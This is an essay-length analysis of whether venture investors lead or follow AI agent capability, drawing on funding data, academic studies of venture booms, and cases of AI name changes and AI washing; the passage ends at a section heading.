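In October 2025, AI agents did poorly on most freelance work. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tested them on 240 projects from 23 fields, and the best agent produced work at least as good as a human professional's on 2.5% of them. By November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), its Claude Fable 5.2 model reached 41.3%, and the next-best models in the company's table reached about 21%.

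US AI funding also grew steeply over the same period, as one would expect if investors were following capability. But the totals cover every kind of AI company, and some of the money for agents clearly came early. *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook* (Wright, Javaheri and colleagues, 2025) counted $3.4 billion of US investment between 2022 and October 2025 in infrastructure for "agentic commerce", in which agents shop and pay for people. Investors made these investments while the best agents were failing at more than 97% of freelance projects.

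Programming is much stronger evidence that investors follow capability and demand. Agents could do useful work there earlier, and customers paid for it. The table compares sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the company's total sales and the money it raised. Sales figures are recent sales scaled up to a full year. The Claude Code figures come from the investment site inter.capital and from 凤凰网's *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), a Chinese article that uses a tracking firm's estimates for the summer. The company totals come from Patience's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

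| Period | Claude Code sales ($bn a year) | All Anthropic sales ($bn a year) | Money raised ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1 (November) | 9 | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | 2.5 (February), over 6 (end of March) | – | 30 |
| Second quarter | over 10 (end of April), over 14 (June) | 47 (late May) | 65 |
| Third quarter | 15.1 (August 10) | – | – |
| Fourth quarter | – | 81 (end of October) | 119.5 |

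Anthropic's sales had grown fivefold in five months when it closed the $65 billion round, so those investors were following demand. However, it had raised about $29 billion before 2026, and some of that paid for the models that made Claude Code possible.

Even specialists can mistake strong demand for a fad. In December 2025, Wright and colleagues listed code generation among the fields that looked overheated. Companies then spent $34 billion on AI coding tools in 2026, according to *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026). The analysts' concern was reasonable for smaller startups, though, because two companies took 70% of that spending.

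High sales would be weaker evidence of demand if Anthropic were selling at a large loss, because its investors would then be paying for part of what customers used. In the first half of 2026, it had an operating loss of $693 million on revenue of $16.3 billion, according to Nolan's (2026) report on its listing documents, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. Customers were therefore covering nearly all of its costs. Some of those customers are startups spending venture money, so demand is less independent of investors than it looks. It is unclear how much of the revenue comes from these startups.

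### Who chooses the capabilities

Most AI startups do not decide what AI can do. Bena and colleagues found that only 1.3% of startups selling generative AI products build core models or similar foundations, and about 95% rely substantially on other companies' models. The founder with the insurance software can decide whether a clerk approves each claim, but the model's ability to work through a complicated claim without losing track depends mainly on the laboratory that trained it.

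The laboratories have their own reasons to build agents. They charge for the use of their models, and an agent working for an hour uses a model far more than someone asking a chatbot a question. Wright and colleagues expect this to make the model companies more profitable. Anthropic's listing documents describe a future with millions of autonomous collaborators working on tasks that last for weeks, according to Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*. A seed fund's preference for agents over copilots probably had little influence on that plan.

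Large technology companies depend on venture funds even less. Google and Microsoft can pay to develop agents out of profits and borrowing, and sell them to existing customers. If investors had refused to fund agent startups, these companies and the laboratories would probably have released similar products, perhaps with fewer versions for particular industries.

Those who think investors set the direction reply that the laboratories need investors too. Anthropic's operations brought in $3.9 billion of cash in the first half of 2026, while its two funding rounds brought in $95 billion. It has promised to spend $900.9 billion on purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Of that, $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030, or about $108 billion a year if spread evenly, which is more than a year of sales at the October rate. The same documents included a warning that growth may slow sharply,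 according to Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*. If investors lost interest, Anthropic would probably have to train its models with far less computing power.

This reply is right about the pace of progress, since investors who put money into agents in 2026 were following a capability that earlier investors had helped to pay for. It is weaker at explaining the direction of progress. Enthusiasm for AI in general lets a lab buy more computing power, but the lab still decides what to train its models to do, and it would have good commercial reasons to choose agents even if its investors had no preference. Much of its money also comes from corporations, asset managers and now public shareholders, so it depends only partly on what venture funds currently favor.

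### Telling leaders from followers

The order of events cannot settle the dispute by itself, because venture investors are expected to fund products before they work. An investor who funded a coding agent in early 2025, expecting the models to be good enough a year later, was ahead of the technology but right about its progress. Judging demand by sales would also make investors look early even when they had judged well, because organisations take time to adopt new tools.

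Comparing fields of work would be more informative. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 fields, and agents will not have improved equally in all of them. If investors follow capability, funding for agents should have grown most in the fields where agents improved most, especially after a new model beat expectations. If they follow fashion, they should have funded agents in many fields at about the same time, including those where agents still failed and few customers were buying.

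Another test is to compare venture-backed startups with similar ones that never raised venture money. If both groups moved from copilots to agents at the same time, better models or customer demand probably caused the move. If the venture-backed startups moved first and the others waited until the products worked, investors probably had more to do with it. This comparison would require funding data that separates agents from copilots within each field, but PitchBook's categories mostly sort companies by the job their software does.

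## The case that booms pay for useful experiments

Venture booms waste a great deal of money, but some economists think the waste is worth it. Cheap money lets investors try ideas they would reject as too risky in a normal year. Most of these ideas fail, but a few become very valuable, and other companies can build on the discoveries. If these economists are right, the fashion view is correct that money changes what gets built, but too pessimistic about the results.

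Carlota Perez gave the best-known historical version of this argument in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides each technological revolution since the late 1700s into two periods. In the first, speculators pour money into the new technology and its infrastructure, usually until a crash. In the second, the rest of the economy spends decades putting what they built to use. Britain's railway mania of the 1840s ruined many investors but left the country with railways. William Janeway, an economist and venture investor, makes a similar case in *Doing Capitalism in the Innovation Economy* (2018). He thinks some waste is unavoidable because nobody can calculate which new technologies will pay, and investors who insisted on good odds would fund too few of them.

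These histories are good evidence that booms can leave something useful behind, but they cannot show that the booms were necessary, because steadier funding might have built the same railways with fewer duplicate lines. Sometimes a boom sets a technology back, as London's arc-lighting bubble did. Better evidence comes from studies of what happens when the supply of venture money changes for reasons unrelated to technology.

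### Separating money from opportunity

Suppose funding for agents doubles, and twice as many good agents appear the following year. The money may have produced the agents, or a better model may have both made them possible and attracted the money. Economists call the difficulty of telling these explanations apart an identification problem.

The decisions of limited partners offer a way around this problem, because they often have little to do with what startups are inventing. Janeway and colleagues explain that limited partners judge venture capital by its past returns, which mostly reflect investments made seven to ten years earlier. Fund managers then draw the money down over three to five years, so extra money committed today reaches many startups long after the reasons for committing it have changed.

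Many institutions also try to keep a fixed share of their assets in venture capital. A $10 billion pension fund with a 5% target, for example, would hold $500 million in venture. If its other investments gained 20%, the fund would grow to $11.9 billion and its venture target would rise to $595 million. It would then need another $95 million of venture investments, even though nothing about startups had changed.

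A change in US pension rules gave economists one of their cleanest tests of how venture capital affects innovation. Until 1979, pension funds mostly stayed out of venture capital because the law required them to invest prudently, and a risky startup looked imprudent. The Department of Labor then clarified that they could take the whole portfolio into account, and their venture investment rose sharply. Kortum and Lerner (2000) used this change to estimate the effect of venture capital on patents. *Short-Term America Revisited?* (Gompers and Lerner, 2003) reports their finding that a dollar of venture capital led to three or four times as many patents as a dollar of ordinary corporate research spending. Venture capital equaled less than 3% of corporate research spending between 1983 and 1992, but may have been responsible for about 10% of US industrial innovation.

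More recently, venture funds lost their bank investors under the Volcker Rule, a US banking regulation that followed the 2008 financial crisis. *Venture Capital and Startup Agglomeration* found that these funds then raised less, startup financing and valuations fell, and startups moved out of the affected states.

But extra money could just push up prices. An earlier study by Gompers and Lerner, also from 2000, covered more than 4,000 ventures between 1987 and 1995. According to Janeway and colleagues, it used similar shifts in supply and found that doubling commitments to venture funds raised startup valuations by 7% to 20%. Investors were paying more for much the same companies, which helps founders but not innovation. Still, valuations rose far less than the money did, so most of the extra money must have gone into more startups, larger rounds or bigger stakes.

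The pension and banking studies are hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the view that investors only follow opportunity. If every worthwhile startup could already find money, a rule about pension funds should not have affected how much people invented. The studies provide much less evidence about whether investors fund the right things when they have more money than usual.

### Riskier startups in busy markets

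Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf tested this directly in *Investment cycles and startup innovation* (2013). They followed 12,285 US startups, which had received their first venture funding between 1985 and 2004, until the end of 2010. They called a quarter active if more startups got their first funding in it than was usual for that part of the period.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf looked at startups' successes as well as their failures, because a high failure rate alone would not show that investors had chosen badly in the active quarters. Risky startups and bad ones are both likely to fail, but only the risky ones also produce some unusually large successes.

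| Average for startups first funded in | Active quarters | Less active quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Startups funded per quarter | 213 | 95 |
| Age at first funding | 2.1 years | 2.4 years |
| Size of first round | $5.9 million | $4.3 million |
| Share that failed | 32% | 18% |
| Share that listed on the stock market | 10% | 13% |
| Value at listing | $376 million | $200 million |
| Patents in first three years, if listed | 6.5 | 5.4 |
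| Citations per patent over three years, if listed | 8.4 | 5.5 |

Startups from the active quarters failed far more often, but those that reached the stock market were worth nearly twice as much. They also had more patents, and later inventors cited those patents more often. One would expect this if investors were taking bigger risks.

Some of the gap in value comes from other differences between the companies, including when they listed. After allowing for these, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf estimate that a startup from a fairly busy quarter (the 75th percentile) was worth about $54 million more at listing than one from a fairly quiet quarter (the 25th). The startup from the busier quarter had a 35% chance of failure, compared with 20% for the other.

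To check whether the pattern came from a change in who was investing, with experts backing the great successes and newcomers backing the failures, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf compared each investor's choices in busy and quiet markets. They found that the same investors took more risk in busy ones. Experienced investors, who had made at least five investments in the previous two years, also had bigger successes. The others had just as many extra failures, but their successes were not measurably larger.

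Finally, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf had to rule out the possibility that risky new technologies had caused the busy markets. They used money raised by buyout funds, which buy established companies, often in old industries such as manufacturing. Limited partners tend to treat buyout and venture funds as one category, so a good period for one brings money to both. The researchers predicted venture activity from the money buyout funds had raised five to eight quarters earlier, and used only that predicted activity in their analysis. With 10% more startups funded, the value at listing rose by about 4.6%, compared with 2.1% in the simpler analysis, and the effect on failures was also slightly larger.

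This method assumes that whatever brings money to buyout funds does not also affect how risky new technology is two years later. That seems reasonable, but low interest rates or general optimism could plausibly do both. The study also covers only 80 quarters and a few booms. Without the startups funded between 1998 and 2000, the effect on failure is less than half as large, though the effect on value at listing hardly changes.

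### Whether the bigger successes pay for the failures

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf did not have the data to say whether the extra risk paid off overall, but their averages allow a rough calculation. Of the startups funded in active quarters, 10% went public, at an average value of $376 million, which works out to $37.6 million per startup funded. In less active quarters, 13% went public, at an average of $200 million, or $26 million per startup funded. Startups funded in active quarters therefore produced 45% more listing value each, from first rounds that were 37% larger. The same calculation for patents and citations gives about 40% more citations per startup.

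By this estimate, a dollar of first-round money did about as well in a boom as at other times. The estimate excludes acquisitions and the cost of later rounds, and the true result for boom money is probably worse, since the adjusted difference in value at listing is much smaller than the raw one. So there is quite strong evidence that booms make investors more adventurous, but only weak evidence that society gets more for each dollar. Booms could still be good for innovation because investors put in much more money.

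Venture money may be less productive in the most extreme booms. In a 2003 chapter, Gompers and Lerner studied 20 manufacturing industries from 1965 to 1992 and found that each venture dollar had about 15% less effect on patents in the 1% of industry-years with the most venture money than in the rest. That result depends on only five or six of the 560 industry-years, and the effect of venture money remained large in them. Such a decline is what one might expect if investors fund the best ideas first, and it suggests that the extra money was less productive but still useful.

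Their examples are more damning than their statistics. In the early 1980s, 19 disk drive makers got venture funding, and the average listed disk drive company then lost 68% of its value in little over a year. In the internet boom, venture investors backed nine competing online pet food suppliers while promising work on energy technology and advanced materials went unfunded. Similar companies often repeated one another's research, competed for the same engineers and sued each other over patents. Investors probably learned very little from the ninth pet food supplier, which would give it little value as an experiment.

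### What happens when the money runs out

If cheap money makes venture investors bolder, scarce money should make them more cautious. Howell, Lerner and colleagues (2020) tested this in *How Resilient is Venture-Backed Innovation?*, using 2.68 million US patents companies applied for over four decades. They measured a patent's importance by how often later patents cited it, compared with other patents from the same month.

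In normal times, a patent from an early-stage venture-backed startup was about three times as likely as other patents to be in the most-cited 1%, but in recessions it was only about twice as likely. In recessions, patents from these startups also drew on a narrower range of fields and cited less academic science. Patents from late-stage startups showed no such decline. The number of early-stage deals fell by about 30% in recessions, while the number of late-stage deals barely changed.

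Recessions affect customers as well as investors, so Howell and colleagues had to ask whether startups simply had fewer good opportunities. Several of their findings suggest that a shortage of money was at least part of the cause:

- The patents of startups that had raised money in the six months before a recession were as good as usual. If opportunities had dried up, these startups should have suffered too.
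- The whole fall in early-stage deals came from companies that were new to the investor. Investors kept supporting the startups they already owned.
- Biotechnology, where demand depends little on the economy, did not gain a larger share of deals in recessions.
- When Covid arrived in March 2020, early-stage deals fell by 34% over the next four months. The industries whose share prices had fallen furthest did not see larger falls in venture deals than others.

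Startups that patented in both good times and bad did not become less inventive. The decline came from the kind of startup that investors chose, or from less inventive companies filing their first patents. A later version of the paper, *Cycles, Clusters, and VC-Backed Innovation* (Howell, Lerner and colleagues, 2020), traced the swings mainly to early-stage investments in startup hubs, where investors moved toward companies closer to making a profit. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf's model of financing risk predicted this behaviour.

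These results support the claim that plentiful money funds bolder experiments, but they also expose a weakness in it. A boom starts many projects that need several more rounds, and the crash that follows can end them before anyone learns whether they work. Townsend (2015), in *Propagation of Financial Shocks*, found that after the internet bubble burst, even companies outside information technology had more trouble raising their next round if their investors had also backed internet startups.

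Investors with more money in internet startups might have happened to back weaker companies, so Townsend also compared investors in the same company. Those with more money in internet startups were less likely to take part in its next funding round, and the company's quality cannot explain that difference. A biotechnology startup could lose its funding because its investors had lost money on internet startups.

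Townsend's result matters for AI because so many venture funds now hold AI startups. If AI funding collapsed, startups in medicine or energy that shared those investors would probably suffer too. The experiments a boom pays for therefore have to make up for the good projects that end in the crash, and none of these studies measures both the gains and the losses.

### Which kind of boom 2026 resembles

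Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf counted a market as busy when many startups got their first funding. A boom can also bring more money to the same number of companies, and then it may produce fewer experiments. Bernstein and co-authors identified this problem in the period after 2014, when late-stage money grew and fewer startups got early funding. In their model, as Janeway and colleagues describe it, early investors try more ideas if late-stage investors fund more companies instead of making bigger investments, because more startups can then be expected to find a next round. When the money goes into bigger rounds, too few experiments get funded and customers have fewer products to choose from.

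Between 2023 and 2025, the American market looked more like the second kind. Walker (2026), in *More money, fewer startups*, used data from Carta, which manages share records for startups. The money going into seed, Series A and Series B rounds rose 57% over those three years, but the number of rounds in the last quarter was only 2% higher than in the first, so the average round must have grown by about half.

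The first half of 2026 is harder to classify. A record number of companies raised a first round, and past experience suggests that such an active market will produce more failures and a few larger successes. But three AI laboratories took 57% of all the money, a higher concentration than any in the studies. Both patterns probably hold, in different parts of the market. The laboratories' giant rounds did not stop other founders from getting started, and may have helped them, since startups can rent the models that the money paid for.

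However, AI coding tools have made it cheaper to start a company, so the record number of first rounds may be due more to technology than to generous investors. Many of the new companies may also fail to raise a second round, because the number of Series A rounds has barely grown, and people may not learn much from an experiment that runs out of money after a year.

The number of startups is also a poor measure of how many different ideas they are trying, since five thousand companies could be testing only a few hundred ideas. Fewer people may also be deciding which ideas get funded. According to the business outlet Prof G Media, the formation of first-time venture funds is on pace for its lowest year since 2016. That could improve the results of each investment, since in the past only experienced investors had bigger successes when markets were busy. But new managers have more reason to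 consider ideas that established funds overlook, so having fewer of them leaves unfashionable ideas with fewer potential funders.

To find out whether the boom in AI agents is paying for useful experiments, someone would have to sort the startups by what they are testing. If hundreds of them are trying different ways to check an agent's work or limit its permissions, investors are funding useful variety. If most sell a similar agent to similar customers, the boom is more like the one in disk drives, where investors funded many companies making similar products.

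### Costs that fall on other people

The discussion so far has covered only the money investors lose when an experiment fails, but employees lose something too. Bai (2025), in *Venture Capital Cycles and the Startup Labor Market*, followed more than 700,000 college-educated workers at 39,000 US startups between 2003 and 2018. To isolate the effect of funding, Bai predicted each local market's funding from what its usual investors were doing elsewhere in the country.

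When local venture funding doubled, startup employment rose by 39%, but departures from startups rose by 44%. Scientists and engineers who joined during a boom advanced more slowly, and after five years were about nine months behind where they would otherwise have been. An engineer with one job at a time can't spread that risk the way a venture fund can across 20 startups. Business staff lost much less, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

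Employees at least choose to join a startup, and they get a salary and often shares in return. Customers also choose to use its product, though they may not understand the risk. Bystanders have no choice. In March 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was then private and heavily backed by venture capital. A study of patents and stock market values would not capture the crash, except perhaps as a small reduction in Uber's market value when it went public the following year.

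The argument that booms pay for useful experiments faces a serious objection when applied to autonomous systems. It assumes that losses from failure are limited, since investors can lose only what they put in, while the gains have no upper limit. But an AI agent can cause damage much larger than the investment. An agent with access to a company's email and payments could leak its customers' records or send money to a thief, and a startup that has spent its seed round cannot compensate the victims.

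Suppose a seed fund puts $5 million into an agent startup that has a 10% chance of making the fund's stake worth $80 million. The fund expects to gain $3 million. To find out whether the product works, the startup sells it to 100 organisations. Each has a 2% chance of a serious breach, which would cost the organisation and the people whose data it holds a combined $2 million. The expected damage is 100 × 0.02 × $2 million, or $4 million. The investment is good for the fund, but the expected result for everyone combined, including the fund, is a $1 million loss.

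These figures are invented, and the calculation also leaves out benefits to other people. If rivals learned something worth $2 million from the startup's experience, or customers saved that much beyond what they paid, the total would be positive again. Such benefits are the main reason economists think society should want more experiments than investors will pay for. For agents, nobody has measured the benefits or the damage to others well enough to say which is larger.

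Booms could make the damage worse. Janeway and colleagues note that investors competing for deals may offer to exercise less control over founders. Quartz's *The venture capital industry can't keep growing forever* attributes mismanagement at Theranos, Uber and WeWork to abundant money and weak oversight. Theranos sold unreliable blood tests to patients, so it hurt people who had never invested in it. It is an imperfect example because much of its money came from wealthy families rather than venture funds, and fraud is different from an honest experiment that goes wrong.

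The failures may also be connected. A thousand experiments are safer than one if they fail independently, but most AI startups build on models from a few companies. A weakness in one of those models could affect hundreds of products at once.

There is another reason the historical evidence may not carry over to agents. Biotechnology and health care companies made up a fifth of the startups that Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf studied, and about a third of those that reached the stock market. Their experiments can hurt people, but a regulator decides when a company may try a new drug on patients, and the company usually has to start with a small number of them. Most business software is released without this kind of check.

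Supporters of the experiment view could accept all this and still want the boom, as long as startups tried their agents on a small scale first. In the example, a trial with five customers would cut the expected damage from $4 million to $200,000 and might reveal most of the same problems. Deployment would then work like staged financing, with each expansion depending on the results of the last. But the startup has a strong reason to expand beyond five customers, because at $30,000 each it needs 34 to reach even the old $1 million revenue mark for a Series A.

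## Whether a fashionable label brings money by itself

A startup that can't find 34 customers in time can impress investors more cheaply by changing what it calls itself. A label effect is the extra money, or the higher price for the same shares, that a new description brings when the business itself hasn't changed.

The more easily a label brings in money, the more fashion changes how companies pitch their products rather than what they build. A strong label effect would therefore weaken the case that investors decide what gets built. For example, a founder might have software that suggests decisions on insurance claims, while her investors want agents. If they fund companies for the label alone, she can call her copilot an agent without changing it. She has to rebuild it only if they check what it does.

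### Companies that changed their names

Stock markets provide the cleanest evidence, because a listed company can change its name on a day when little else about it changes, and its share price is public. Economists measure the response with an event study, which subtracts the return expected from the wider market's movements from the share's actual return. The difference is called the abnormal return. If the market rises by 2% and a share that usually moves in step with it rises by 10%, the abnormal return is 8%.

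In *A Rose.com by Any Other Name* (2001), Cooper, Dimitrov and Rau followed 95 companies that took internet names in 1998 and 1999. The companies' shares gained about 74% more than expected over the ten days around the announcement, according to Lamont in *Name changes as a bubble symptom*. The gain was similar whether or not a company did much business online, and it lasted until the dot-com crash, as Brown (2026) notes in *A rose ai by any other name*. Any name change might draw attention to a neglected share, so the economists also compared these companies with others that took names unrelated to the internet. The shares of companies with internet names still outperformed them by 72% over 11 days, according to Akyildirim, Corbet and colleagues in *The Impact of Blockchain Related Name Changes on Corporate Performance*.

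Almost all of the 95 companies traded outside the major exchanges, in markets where prices jump easily. The study is strong evidence that a word could move an obscure company's share price during a mania, but much weaker evidence about larger companies.

A new name often comes with a new strategy, which might be valuable in itself. But Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management, points out that shares also jump when a company already happens to have the right word in its name. Shares of Greenland Technologies, an industrial machinery company in New Jersey, swung in March 2025 and again in January 2026 on news about the territory of Greenland. The company has no connection to the territory, so some investors were evidently trading on the name.

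Blockchain names also brought gains, though researchers disagree about how long the gains lasted. *Blockchain hysteria* (Jain and Jain, 2019) found that companies adding "blockchain" or "bitcoin" to their names beat the market for two months, but their abnormal returns turned negative five months after the change. Akyildirim and colleagues compared 82 companies that took crypto or ordinary new names between the end of 2015 and mid-2019, and found that those with crypto names kept a premium for up to six months. In most cases, the researchers found no change in the company beyond its name and image.

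These findings may conflict less than they seem to. A share that gains 50% in two months and falls 10% in the fifth is still 35% above its starting price. The samples are also small. Lamont counts only 31 crypto names in the second study, so a few extreme cases could change the average.

No comparable event study of AI names seems to exist yet. By April 2026 Lamont had found 33 AI-themed name changes on major US exchanges since 2023, more than half of them in 2025. Lamont listed 11 earlier changes and knew of no spectacular gains from them. Then the shoe company Allbirds announced it would become NewBird AI, and its shares rose 582% in a day. Myseum, which had annual revenue of $550, became Myseum.AI, and its shares rose 129%.

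Allbirds is a poor test of whether a name alone raises a share price, because it was also selling its shoe business and planning to raise $50 million for AI computing infrastructure. Short sellers had bet against almost a fifth of its shares, according to Intelligize's *Allbirds Does Some Sole Searching*. They had borrowed shares and sold them, hoping to buy them back for less. Some probably rushed to buy when the price rose, which would have pushed it up further. The price went from about $2 to over $24, then fell to under $10 by the end of April.

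The Singing Machine Company, which sold karaoke equipment, became Algorhythm Holdings in September 2024. It is on Lamont's list, but its share price did not jump spectacularly after the name change. Brown reports that the price tripled only later, on news about AI software for filling trucks more efficiently, and then fell back to where it had been when the company sold karaoke equipment. A claim about a product seems to have moved Algorhythm's share price much more than the new name did.

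Farran (2026), in *AI Rebrands*, found at least 28 US-listed companies that had rebranded or pivoted toward AI since 2023. At their peaks, they were worth a combined $8.7 billion (106%) more than in the week before the change, but they have since lost more than half of that gain.

Measuring to the peak exaggerates the effect because it includes rises that happen by chance. A share that moves at random with a volatility of 100% a year, which is plausible for a small speculative company, has roughly an even chance of trading 50% above its starting price at some point in the next year. The figures also imply that the 28 companies were worth an average of about $290 million each beforehand, compared with $22 million for Allbirds. Much of the total may therefore come from a few larger companies with real AI businesses, such as the former crypto miner Cipher Digital.

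Studies of what bigger companies say about AI find smaller effects. *AI Washing* (Li, 2025) studied 721 US public companies outside the technology industry, using managers' prepared remarks to investors and employees' résumés. Talking about AI raised share prices around the day of the remarks, but it didn't predict more AI hiring over the next two years. Over the following 180 trading days, only the companies that employed more AI staff had better returns. *The Effect of AI Investment Announcements on Adopting Companies Abnormal Returns* (Kurter and Bhatti) looked at 138 announcements by 53 of Britain's largest listed companies and describes the effect as marginal.

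### Investors who can look inside

Most people who bought Myseum's shares had probably never spoken to anyone who worked there. A venture investor can call a startup's customers, watch the product work and hire an engineer to read the code. A stock trader may also buy a share knowing that the company's new name means nothing, and still make money by selling it a day later. Venture investors can't sell that quickly.

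Duncan Di Biase of Raising Partners, an investment consultancy, says in TechHQ's *AI will attract investors, but only substance pays* that the word "AI" gets investors to open a pitch deck and arrange a first meeting. They then go through the finances and the product, and lose trust in a founder who has exaggerated. If Di Biase is right, the label strongly affects who gets a meeting but has little effect on who gets money. This is a consultant's experience rather than data, but it fits some of the evidence on professional investors. Li found that institutional investors discounted a company's talk about AI when its hiring did not match.

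Wen and Guo (2026), in *Talk, Walk, and Market Response*, found something similar among about 2,300 listed Chinese companies outside finance and information technology. They scored each company's AI rhetoric by counting AI terms in its reports and having an AI model judge whether its presentation slides exaggerated. Their measure of real investment combined patents, software assets and spending on technical staff. Short-term investors bought into companies with more rhetoric. Long-term funds, which often visit companies, reduced their holdings in those with a lot of rhetoric and little investment. This result may overstate the funds' insight, because the researchers identified these companies partly by their low investment over the following year. Trouble at a company might cause it both to cut investment and to lose shareholders.

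A label may also have a larger effect in private markets. Investors cannot easily bet against a startup, so sceptics stay away and the keenest bidder sets the price. Startups also raise money in stages, so a seed investor who sees through a label may still pay extra for it if Series A investors seem likely to believe it. Stock traders can have the same motive, but over a shorter period.

### The price gap between AI startups and others

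In 2019 the London firm MMC Ventures examined 2,830 European startups that were thought to be AI companies. It found no evidence of AI in the products, websites and documents of 40% of them, or about 1,130, TechHQ reported. MMC's David Kelnar described these as companies that "people assume and think are AI companies", so some of them may have got the label from journalists or databases. Many people nevertheless took the finding as proof of widespread dishonesty.

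The finding is mainly of historical interest now that any startup can rent a model. Walker (2026) reports in *AI Buzzwords in Your Pitch Deck Will Not Cut It* that AI companies took half of the money invested in software startups on Carta in 2025, or 48% excluding the largest late-stage rounds. Walker argues that investors now expect AI by default. If so, the label does little to set a startup apart.

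MMC also estimated that startups with the AI label attracted 15% to 50% more funding than other technology companies. This difference doesn't isolate the effect of the label, because companies building AI may have needed more money for specialists and computing. A much better test would have compared the 1,130 startups without visible AI to ordinary software companies of the same age and size. If those startups had raised more, the label would have been the most likely explanation.

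The gap in 2026 is larger, but it also doesn't show that the AI label itself raises valuations. The median Series A valuation was $83 million for AI startups and $44 million for others. If investors valued every startup at 25 times its annual revenue, regardless of its label, median revenues of $3.3 million for AI startups and $1.8 million for others would produce the whole gap. AI startups might also be growing faster or have founders with better records.

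The gap could also understate the label's effect. If weak companies start calling themselves AI companies, they lower the group's median, even if the label gets each of them a better price.

### A study that found no difference in funding

*Do AI startups receive systematically higher funding than non-AI startups?* (Sudarmaji, 2026) found no funding premium for AI startups. The study compared how much 2,850 startups had raised in their latest round, using a public dataset from the data-sharing site Kaggle. It counted a startup as AI if the description of its core technology contained terms such as "machine learning".

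| | AI startups | Other startups |
|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,156 | 1,694 |
| Average latest round | $115.2 million | $118.0 million |
| Median latest round | $51.7 million | $53.0 million |
| Average employees | 498 | 526 |

After allowing for founding year, number of employees, market size and industry, Sudarmaji estimated that AI startups raised $0.9 million more than other startups, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sudarmaji concluded that buzzwords no longer sway investors easily.

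Controlling for the number of employees is a mistake if the aim is to measure how the label affects funding, because startups use funding to hire people. Suppose the AI label helps one startup raise $20 million while an otherwise identical startup without the label raises $10 million, and each hires one person for every $200,000. The first has 100 employees and the second has 50. The regression compares the first with another startup with 100 employees, which has probably also raised about $20 million, so the effect of the label disappears. The industry control causes a similar problem, because "AI & Machine Learning" is one of the 15 industries.

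This mistake alone can't explain the result, since the simple averages show no premium either. Controlling for the number of employees seems to have raised the estimate. AI startups had 28 fewer employees on average, and each additional employee was associated with about $0.13 million more funding. That accounts for about $3.6 million of the $3.7 million difference between the raw gap (−$2.8 million) and the adjusted gap ($0.9 million).

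The size of the rounds is a bigger problem. A label should matter most at the seed stage, when investors have little else to go on, but the average round in this sample was about six times the size of a typical Series A. If AI startups raised $4 million at seed and others raised $3 million, a premium of a third, the average for all AI startups in the sample would rise by about $0.13 million, because only 13% of them were at that stage. The study's margin of error is roughly $11 million either way, so it could have missed a large label effect among young companies.

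The data also look unlike any real population of startups. The sample contains 345 companies at the pre-seed stage and 336 that had listed on the stock market, although very few startups ever list. The 15 industries each received between 5.6% and 8.1% of the money. A dataset filled in at random would look much like this, and no label in it would predict anything. The paper's count of AI startups by stage also adds up to 924, not 1,156, which is another reason to give the result very little weight.

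### AI washing and agent washing

AI washing means claiming that a product uses AI when it uses little or none. The case most relevant to venture capital is that of Nate, a shopping app. In April 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Department of Justice brought civil and criminal cases against its founder, Albert Saniger. According to Nisli's summary of the SEC's complaint, Saniger told seed and Series A investors that the app used AI to complete online purchases without human help, with a success rate of 93% to 97%. Contract workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were handling most of the orders. Nate raised over $42 million between 2019 and 2022 on these claims.

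The complaint alleges that engineers processed orders by hand while investors watched demonstrations. Inspecting a company therefore protects investors less than it seems to when the founder controls what they see. But Nate's investors were paying for more than a label, because an app that really completed 95% of purchases without staff would have been a far better business than one that hired people to do it. After a news report exposed the practice in June 2022, Nate failed to raise its next round and closed, so investors evidently cared whether the claim was true.

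*AI Washing* (2026), a survey by the law firm Debevoise, reports that the SEC has also settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. Delphia said it trained its AI models on client data, but the SEC found no support for this. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor". Both were selling a service to customers, so their cases don't show that AI claims attract venture money.

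The number of prosecutions doesn't reliably show how common AI washing is among startups. Companies that raise money privately do not have to show their pitch decks to the SEC, so a false claim may stay hidden unless an investor or employee reports it. Nisli adds that a case is much harder to bring when a founder has exaggerated something real. The claim "our app completes 95% of orders without help" is either true or false, but a prosecutor would struggle to disprove "our app is intelligent".

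Agent washing is the same practice with the word "agent", usually applied to a chatbot, a copilot or a fixed script. Debevoise's survey includes no case about it, though Nate allegedly claimed to buy things without human help, which was a claim to have an agent before the word was fashionable. Because the line between copilots and agents is blurred, agent washing is hard to prove, and funding for "agents" overstates how many autonomous systems are in use. A relabelled copilot still needs a person to approve its work, so it carries less risk than its name suggests.

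False claims could still do harm by drawing money away from companies doing real research. Wen and Guo tested this by industry. In industries where the average rhetoric score was one point higher, companies applied for 12.3% fewer invention patents a year later and 15.8% fewer after two years. The two-year difference was larger among industries with the most talk about AI.

These figures are probably too weak to show that AI washing crowds out invention. Companies in an industry running out of ideas may apply for fewer patents and talk more about AI to make up for it. One point is the typical difference between individual companies. Whole industries would usually differ by less, so the effect in practice would be smaller than the figures suggest. The figures also cover established listed companies, whose money comes from different investors than a startup's.

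The same study is more convincing on whether talking about AI leads companies to invest in technology. Companies that talked more about AI did invest more in technology than others in their industry. But when a given company increased its talk, its investment did not rise over the following year, and among companies short of money it fell slightly. Wen and Guo also report that 12.4% of their quarterly observations combined a lot of rhetoric with little investment, which they defined as being in the top 30% for rhetoric and the bottom half for investment. That is less than the 15% expected if rhetoric and investment were unrelated.

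### How to test the label on venture deals

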